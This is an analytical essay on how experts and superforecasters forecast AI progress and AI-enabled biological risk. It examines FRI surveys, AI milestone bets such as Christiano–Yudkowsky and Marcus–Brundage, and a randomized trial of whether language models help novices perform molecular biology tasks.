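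There is still a good argument for 1.5%. The respondents gave that figure before they knew the result, and its condition has since been met. They cannot object that success came sooner than they expected, because they gave the figure for a scenario with a match by early 2026. Models had improved further by then, so if anything the real situation went beyond the one they had considered.

Only 3% of those invited took part, according to *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. FRI asked about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, which may have discouraged many. People who worry about engineered pandemics were probably more willing to spend that long on the survey, which could have inflated the figures, but nobody has measured the size of this effect. The bias may also matter less for the difference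 between a respondent's two forecasts than for the baseline. The post therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody should change their views much because of the results, given the low response and a topic that may be a fringe concern.

Even without selection bias, 46 answers leave a lot of uncertainty about the median. A standard 95% interval for it runs from about the 16th lowest answer to the 31st lowest. That range can be very wide when answers differ by orders of magnitude, as forecasts of rare epidemics tend to. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

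A year without such an epidemic barely favours one figure over the other, so experience will not correct a mistake soon. It would take roughly 90 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by three to one. One epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, though people would then argue about whether AI contributed to it.

An independent estimate would help, but the obvious candidate, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, is not fully independent. It thanks FRI and Bridget Williams, the lead author of the 2025 study, for helping to run a forecasting survey.

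To forecast the risk after a VCT result, an expert has to judge what the score shows about a model's abilities, and then how a model with those abilities would affect the world. Biologists and biosecurity researchers have relevant knowledge for the second step. The first also requires an understanding of AI, which their predicted dates suggest many of them lacked. They may have thought that only a system far more capable than a 2025 chatbot could match a top team on the test, and estimated the risk at 1.5% with that system in mind.

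So if an expert looks closely at o3 and decides that it is good at this sort of question but not much else, they can settle on an estimate below 1.5% without being inconsistent.

Some facts support such a change. o3 outscored 94% of individual virologists, and SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training data contain the consensus of the whole field. The test also covers only single exchanges, as Bryce Cai of SecureBio points out, so an expert who had imagined an AI guiding someone through months of failed experiments can fairly say that the VCT does not test this. Cai's *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* describes newer tests in which AI agents carry out biological tasks themselves.

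The same error could mean that 1.5% is too low. Experts who underestimated AI's progress in virology may also have underestimated its progress in planning, using software tools and explaining things to beginners. By 2028 all of these abilities could be much better than the experts had assumed, even in the scenario where AI matched the top team. Their error is therefore a reason to trust the 1.5% less, but it doesn't show whether to raise or lower it.

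An episode from the VCT project illustrates the experts' unfamiliarity with AI. After finishing the test, SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether a language model that matched their performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none said they used language models in their work, even though such a model already existed. Their answers also suggest that a capability can exist for some time without having the effect experts expect, because the people who could benefit aren't using it. A would-be attacker might be just as slow to use it, or might have a stronger reason to try.

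After the VCT result was public, FRI began another survey with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their initial median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, even though Parry and colleagues used a slightly broader definition that also included outbreaks causing at least $1 trillion in damage. About three quarters of the panel gave 1% or less. If the 1.5% had described what well-informed people would think once AI matched the top virologists, this panel should have given much higher figures.

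The result is a good reason not to present 1.5% as the current view of experts in general. It doesn't show that anyone broke a commitment, because the two panels contained different mixes of people. Members of the second panel may never have thought the VCT was important, or may not have known about o3's result.

The coherence argument applies only to the people who gave the forecasts. An expert whose own numbers were 0.3% and 1.5% needs to explain why if they still say 0.3%. A government official reading the survey made no such commitment and should treat both medians as evidence, along with the later panel's lower figure. The official could reasonably think the risk is somewhat higher than 0.3%, since the experts had said in advance that this capability would worry them, but it would be a mistake to treat 1.5% as a measurement. Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the FRI study and works at SecureBio,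 seems to agree that the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk is unsettled. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes it as an open question.

### The planned resurvey

FRI told TIME in 2025 that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would, and that the work would take months. As of early December 2026, FRI does not appear to have published any results.

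The Forecasting Research Institute's other surveys cannot take its place. The panel that Parry and colleagues resurveyed had not made the 2025 forecasts, and its members were reacting to a different result. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 that also used a separate panel. The experts and superforecasters in that survey thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

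A useful resurvey would compare each person's new forecast for 2028 with their own conditional forecast, because the change in the group's median could mislead. In the example with three invented experts, if Expert 1 stayed at 0.1%, Expert 2 moved to 1.5% and Expert 3 moved to 3%, the median would be 1.5%, as predicted, even though one expert had ignored their commitment and another had given three times the figure they had promised.

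FRI would also need to ask what else had changed the respondents' minds. Someone who now says 0.6% might have decided the VCT was a poor test, or might accept the full increase but think companies have since introduced good safeguards. FRI asked about safeguards as well as capabilities in the original survey, so it could separate these explanations by asking respondents to forecast the risk again under the safeguards they had assumed at the time.

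Delay makes this harder. In the spring of 2025, FRI could have told respondents about o3 and asked for new estimates before they had learned much else. Since then, more than a year of new models and laboratory studies may also have changed their views. Many will also have read that their own survey found a fivefold increase, so a respondent who gives 1.5% now may be recalling that result instead of making a new estimate.

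## Forecasts and bets about AI progress that have come due

Like the biosecurity experts who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, superforecasters, AI researchers and well-known critics have put dates or probabilities on AI milestones since 2021. Many of those forecasts have now come due, so anyone can check whether they were too slow or too fast. It is harder to tell whether people who forecast progress well also deserve more trust about AI's dangers.

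### The 2022 tournament and its accuracy review

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts, and the 172 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probabilities that the superforecasters and domain experts gave to four AI results that later happened.

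| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

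Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The ratio between the columns favours the experts by a factor of two to four on each of the four results. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to one, but only if the results were independent. All four depended on the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

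Domain experts also expected faster change in climate technology than superforecasters did, but it didn't happen. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen were also less accurate. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which helped the AI experts and hurt the climate experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change.

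The review also checked whether people with better short-term records gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the comparison included all 169 participants, a correlation of about 0.15 would have been significant, so a strong link is unlikely. A moderate one could still exist, because 38 questions on mixed subjects are only a rough measure of a person's skill at forecasting AI. For now, neither the superforecasters' general record nor the AI experts' record on the benchmarks proves that group's risk estimates right, whether the superforecasters' low ones or the experts' higher ones.

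More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize problems

FRI now also surveys a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

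In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, so AI was already close to the median forecast for the end of the year before the survey closed.

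Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

The largest misses concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters on the panel answered a question about the other six (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The table also includes a survey of AI researchers that Todd cites, Metaculus users' forecasts on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize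 Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), and a forecast that Alexander attributes to top human and AI forecasters.

| Forecasters | Time of forecast | When or whether AI would solve a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Panel experts (median) | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users | About November 2025 | 38% that AI would solve the next one |
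| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 |

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. The volunteers who maintain Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day. AI had solved two of the problems within months of the 5% forecast.

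A few people had made much closer forecasts. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. A rival solved one a couple of months after that period ended. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, with predicting the progress in July 2025, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd's own estimate had been a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

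The low forecasts may still score well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute agrees. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so no proof from 2026 can qualify by the end of 2027. Mayland had spotted the rule and gave only 2% for 2027, which will earn a nearly perfect score, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

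The same rule makes the panel's 20% for 2030 hard to interpret. Some panelists may have doubted that AI could do the mathematics, while others may have expected the institute to be slow to approve a proof. The institute took seven years after publication to approve the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Alexander treats the 5% as a failed forecast but doesn't name its source. If that forecast's question also required the institute's approval, the question will resolve as no, and the forecasters will look well calibrated even though, in the ordinary sense, they failed to foresee what happened.

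The panel had already begun to expect somewhat more from AI before these proofs. FRI asked the same people in mid-2025 and spring 2026 how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the individual forecasts moved by less than a point. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert still expected it in 2050.

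### Predictions that expected too much

Some forecasts were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the answers of 421 people, mostly readers of a newsletter about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The group's median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the end of 2025 was 88%, and the actual best was 80.9%. The group also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

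But the same forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. They were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%, and on the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, which they predicted would be $16 billion and was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Similarly, skill at short-term forecasting in FRI's tournament wasn't associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

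Individuals made bolder claims. *2025 in AI predictions* records Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, but it did not. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. This did not happen, but the first solution came about eight months after the deadline, whereas the AI researchers' median date was off by 28 years.

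How one-sided the record looks depends on whose forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and by September 2026 it counted four of the five settled ones as missed. Loud predictions are almost by definition unusually bold, while surveys include the much larger number of people who expected less. Todd looked at both and found company leaders slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

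Expert surveys don't always underestimate AI progress either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions of 352 AI scientists with what had happened six years later. Across 32 milestones, it found no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress.

The errors also vary by task. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, listed pairs of tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. Cotra scored these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, with several systems earning full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Organising a 100-guest wedding was still far off, and nobody had clearly shown an AI organising a child's birthday party. Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones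 30–50% faster than predicted overall, but saw no need to automatically raise the probabilities of more extreme milestones. This was partly because tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast are also easier for AI.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, have long disagreed about how AI will transform the world. Christiano expects fairly continuous progress with visible economic effects along the way, while Yudkowsky thinks the decisive advances could be abrupt. In late 2021 they looked for something to bet on and settled on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

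Christiano also did something rare in public bets. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, he wrote down how a gold medal would change his views:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%.
- His probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden rise in AI capability, would go from 30% to perhaps 50%.
- Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, since 16% is twice 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit.

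He also said the result would be weak evidence about deep facts of intelligence, or about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people are working, because few had worked on proving theorems. A silver or bronze medal would change none of these estimates.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Even Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's result, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* having once thought gold in 2025 really unlikely. Christiano had tried to clear up some confusion over the deadline in comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the bet. The market resolved as yes, which Christiano confirmed.

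Christiano's figures imply that his estimate for 2040 should have risen by about 15 points, but part of that rise should have come before July 2025. An AI system had reached silver standard in 2024, so the gold medals were much less surprising than they would have been in 2022. His figures also imply an estimate of 23.7% if no AI won gold. Someone who shared both conditional forecasts but gave gold a 50% chance should already have been at about 32%.

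This helps to reconcile Christiano's large promised update with Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), which argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had called medals a fickle measure because AI systems and people find different problems difficult. That earlier warning makes the later conclusion seem less like an excuse for ignoring an inconvenient result.

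The bet settled very little of the larger dispute. Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that they had reached it only after he named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe. They couldn't turn those into a workable bet. Christiano had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found none that would resolve in time. So they bet on a question to which they happened to assign different probabilities, though it wasn't central to their disagreement. Christiano confirmed the result in the discussion, but neither of them gave revised estimates there. After the medals, one reader remarked on having lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

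The investor Michael Vassar, who lost a separate $500 bet on the same contest, had raised this problem beforehand. According to *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, he asked how winning such a bet could actually lead people to revise their beliefs.

### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who expects rapid progress, agreed a broader test in December 2024. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are things an ordinary adult might do:

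- follow a new film
- follow a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn a new video game within hours

Two tasks need professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-level book, writing an Oscar-level screenplay, making a Nobel-level discovery, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

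Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus does. At those odds, Brundage's side is a good bet only for someone who puts his chance of winning above 91%. Marcus's side is a good bet for anyone who puts it lower, so Marcus's own estimate is harder to infer, and the announcement includes a warning not to try. The money matters less than it appears to, because both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. An early forecast on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was that Brundage had only a 17% chance of winning.

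The bet remains open in December 2026. Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least two of the four hardest. Recent progress in computer-checked mathematics makes the proof task look achievable, though the terms require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. He would also need the book, the screenplay or the discovery. AI has solved problems that mathematicians would count among the greatest in their field, but the discovery has to be "Nobel-caliber" and made with little or no human involvement. A panel of judges with broad discretion will have to interpret both conditions.

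Unlike most bettors, the two agreed beforehand that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They didn't say what they would conclude from seven, or connect either result to the risk of harm, and they note that the bet doesn't address whether AGI would be a good thing. One of the tasks closely resembles a question from FRI's 2023 collaboration, where neither side's median member expected AI writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code to change their risk estimate much, if at all.

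### Shared tests without a bet

In two exchanges in 2025, the participants looked for common ground without staking money. In the first, published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed whether AI systems can learn what they need for real work inside a laboratory or have to acquire it slowly through use in the world. A system that was trained in simulation and then did unfamiliar real jobs well with very little extra practice would be hard to reconcile with Narayanan's expectation of gradual progress. Cotra's faster scenarios would look less likely if systems excelled on benchmarks year after year but kept failing at ordinary errands.

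Later that year, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", published a joint statement with "AI 2027"'s main authors, whose scenario has AI automating its own development within a few years. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that strong AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal at all. They also agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and might still regularly fail at mundane tasks.

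Given that agreement, a high FrontierMath score was never going to settle this argument, since neither side can expect a result they both predict to narrow the gap. The mixed results Cotra describes, with perfect Olympiad marks but no birthday parties planned, are also about what both groups had expected. The speed of progress is more informative. Todd cites an estimate that AI has advanced 70–90% as fast as in "AI 2027", so the scenario was somewhat too fast but much closer than most surveys. The scenario could fairly get credit for that, but Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the economy has hardly changed, since Todd agrees that large effects on output and employment haven't appeared.

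### What a missed date shows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two forecasters both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 3% and the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2030 at 10%. The first thinks the risk is 3% whenever powerful AI arrives. The second thinks it is 10% if powerful AI arrives by 2030, because nobody will be ready, and 2% if it arrives later, for a weighted average of 2.8%. If powerful AI arrives in 2029, both were equally wrong about the date, but only the second should change their risk estimate, raising it to 10%.

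In both cases, a missed date discredits the timetable and is a good reason to distrust the forecaster's next one. Todd drew that lesson and reports more accurate forecasts after adjusting to the faster trend. But a miss changes a risk estimate only if the forecaster had tied the risk to the date. Christiano came closest to doing this in public, but he tied the Olympiad result to when and how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, not to how dangerous it would be.

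In FRI's 2023 collaboration, the sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030 than the concerned participants did. The people less worried about AI therefore made the better forecast, but being right about a milestone doesn't show that they are right about the risk.

But some of those sceptics had linked risk to dates without being asked. They put most of the danger after 2100, and their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was more than four centuries away. They were less worried about this century partly because they expected AI to develop slowly. If they came to think that date was centuries too late, they should move some of the later risk into this century. They could reply that proofs in mathematics are very weak evidence about when AI will replace humans in this way, and the median sceptic had said that such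 a proof would not change their estimate. To find out what would change it, FRI could ask each sceptic to estimate the risk by 2100 under several arrival dates, and to name the milestones that would make them expect an earlier date.

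## A laboratory trial whose result was forecast in advance

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting molecular biology tasks, about half with help from AI models. Before anyone knew the result, 77 forecasters predicted how many would succeed and estimated the risk of a major disease outbreak. Most of the forecasters estimated that risk again three months later, after seeing the result. This is probably the closest anyone has come to running the full protocol on an AI risk.

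The forecasters had no part in designing the trial, so it was not an adversarial collaboration. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, approached FRI only in August 2025, the trial's last month. By then nobody could change the tasks or the number of participants.

### The trial and its result

The participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) were mostly undergraduates from around Boston, and half studied a biological science. None had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants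 worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had equipment and materials but no instruction, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group they belonged to.

The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

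The table adds the success rates that Hong and colleagues had assumed when they decided how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Assumed beforehand (internet / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | – |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 53% / 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 58.5% / 85.5% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 42% / 63% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | – |
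| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **18.8% / 40.4%** |

The planners expected AI to help most with assembling DNA and least with growing cells, but the opposite happened. Their estimate for growing cells without AI was almost exactly right. The other two core tasks were far harder than the planners had assumed, which is why so few people finished all three.

When the team counted every participant, the groups did not differ significantly on any individual task, though growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the team compared the groups on several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one result at that level is only modest evidence.

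AI users also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the team fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). These figures use more of the data than the main comparison does, but they carry less weight than a registered result would because the team chose the model after the trial.

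### What nine completions can rule out

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that, with nine completions in total, one or two lucky participants could change the result substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

The trial rules out more when the effect is measured in percentage points. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. The interval excludes both the 21.6-point rise that the planners had assumed and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' median predictions, which were 12% without AI and 27% with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

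But the same two predictions imply that AI multiplies success by 2.25, and the trial's interval for the ratio includes that figure. A forecast that a quarter of novices would succeed with AI was therefore wrong, but a forecast only that AI would double a novice's small chance of success could still be right. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet group's success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

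The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they left a determined novice's chance of success in the laboratory unchanged. A change in that chance matters even if the chance is tiny, because doubling it can double the chance that an attack succeeds.

If Active Site had collected the forecasts before recruiting anyone, it might have run a larger trial. The planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which takes about 75 people per group. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 12% to 27% takes about 115 per group. The forecasters were also too optimistic, but less so than the planners.

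### Who predicted the result best

The table shows the median predictions that Parry and colleagues report for FRI's panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, with the gap and the ratio between them.

| | Internet only | With AI | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
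| **Trial result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.79** |

Superforecasters' median forecasts came closest to both success rates, virologists' were furthest away, and biosecurity experts' fell in between. Virologists know the work best, but after years of doing it they may forget how hard it is for a beginner.

The virologists' forecasts look better on the question the trial was meant to answer, how much difference AI makes. Their two medians imply that AI raises success by a third, almost exactly what the later pooled model estimated for the core tasks. So they may have been roughly right about AI's effect, even though they seem to have badly misjudged how well novices would do. This comparison is rough because Parry and colleagues don't report each group's median expected effect.

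Parry and colleagues describe the order of the groups as robust. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. That leaves a fair chance that other forecasters from the same backgrounds would have finished in a different order. In conventional tests, no group differed significantly from the rest of the panel. The difference closest to significance was between the virologists' predictions for the AI group and everyone else's (P = 0.065). For superforecasters against all the experts, the P values were 0.239 with AI and 0.727 without it. These tests compare means, which a few extreme answers can shift, so they don't directly test the medians.

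Resampling the forecasters also can't show how they would have done on another trial. Most people guessed too high, so whoever guessed lowest did best. If the tasks had been a little easier, the biosecurity experts might have done best. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments, so a habit of guessing low may be useful in general. But it would work poorly for AI benchmarks, where superforecasters' low guesses have been the least accurate.

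FRI also scored each person on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. None were virologists, though about three would be expected if accuracy were unrelated to background.

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), argues that it helped establish what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That seems right, within limits. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. That range includes the superforecasters' 8% and the whole panel's 12%, but is far below the virologists' 30%.

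### How far the risk estimates moved

Of the 77 forecasters, 65 gave a new estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Most people had overestimated how much AI would help, so, as one would expect, most of those who changed their minds became less worried. If the 35 people who changed their risk estimates had each been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time.

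The size of the change is much less certain. The main text of Parry and colleagues' post gives 0.3% as the first-round median for all 77 forecasters, but a footnote gives 0.3% as the median for the 65 who returned and implies that the median for all 77 was 0.2%. If the footnote is right, leaving out the twelve who did not return shifts the median by as much as the trial did.

In response to the result, the panel lowered its forecasts of the chance that novices could recover a virus from start to finish by notably more than its forecasts of the chance of an outbreak. Respondents evidently thought that the chance of an outbreak also depends on things the trial didn't test, such as who wants to cause one and how often professional laboratories have accidents.

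The 30 people who didn't change their forecasts may have had good reasons. Some may have predicted the result. Others may have thought the trial irrelevant to outbreaks, or have based their forecast for 2028 on the models they expected by then. But some may have been surprised by the result and ignored it, despite having said beforehand that such a result would reassure them. The number of unchanged forecasts doesn't show how many people fall into each group.

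### The risks stated for future trials

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the outbreak risk for several possible results. FRI's earlier survey had used benchmark scores and other capabilities as conditions. Here the condition was a measured effect on people, so estimating the risk from the result requires fewer additional assumptions.

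The figures come from different rounds, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Question | Round | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Success with AI in the 2025 trial | First | 27% |
| Outbreak risk, before the result | First | 0.3% |
| Outbreak risk, after the result | Resurvey | 0.2% |
| Outbreak risk if a repeat finds 5% success with AI | Probably resurvey | 0.3% |
| Outbreak risk if a repeat finds 25% with AI and 5% without | Probably resurvey | 0.7% |
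| Outbreak risk if a repeat finds 50% success | Probably resurvey | 1.3% |

The post's text doesn't specify which round the last three figures come from. FRI seems to have asked these questions in both rounds, since Parry and colleagues remark that the answers were closer together in the resurvey. The wording of the questions suggests that the figures come from the resurvey, because it describes a future trial in which "still only 5%" of the internet group succeed, and nobody knew the 5% figure before the result.

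The law of total probability supports the same conclusion. In the first round, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025. Someone who expected that, and who would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat found 25%, should already have had a baseline of around 0.7%, not 0.3%. After the result, forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% in a 2026 repeat, which fits a low baseline much better. The fit is still imperfect, because the resurvey's baseline of 0.2% is lower than the risk under any of the three imagined results, but small differences between medians from different people could explain that.

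The three conditional medians lie close to a straight line. The risk is about 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for every 1% of novices who succeed with AI, which gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. On this reading, most of the current risk does not come from AI helping novices, but most of it would if half of all novices could do the work. The fixed 0.2% also explains why a fivefold rise in success only about doubles the risk. The line shouldn't be taken as a causal estimate, because a trial in which 50% succeeded would also suggest that AI had become much more useful to trained biologists.

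### Did people update as they had said they would?

As with FRI's earlier survey, finding out requires comparing each person's stated risk with the estimate that person gave afterwards. The counts of who changed their estimates are not enough. As of early December 2026, FRI does not appear to have published such a comparison, and neither the trial paper nor the posts by Active Site and METR contain one.

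Suppose three people each start with a risk estimate of 1%. Ana says that a trial showing no benefit from AI would lower her estimate to 0.5%, and after such a trial she gives 0.5%. Ben says it would make no difference and stays at 1%. Carl says it would lower his to 0.4% but also stays at 1%. Only Carl departed from his forecast, but FRI's published counts would group him with Ben because both left their estimates unchanged.

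FRI probably has most of the data it needs, because it must have matched people's answers across the two rounds to count how many raised their estimates and how many lowered them. It could plot each person's announced change against their actual change. The points would lie near a line with a slope of one if people changed their estimates by the amounts they had announced, and the fitted line would be flat if the announcements were unrelated to the actual changes.

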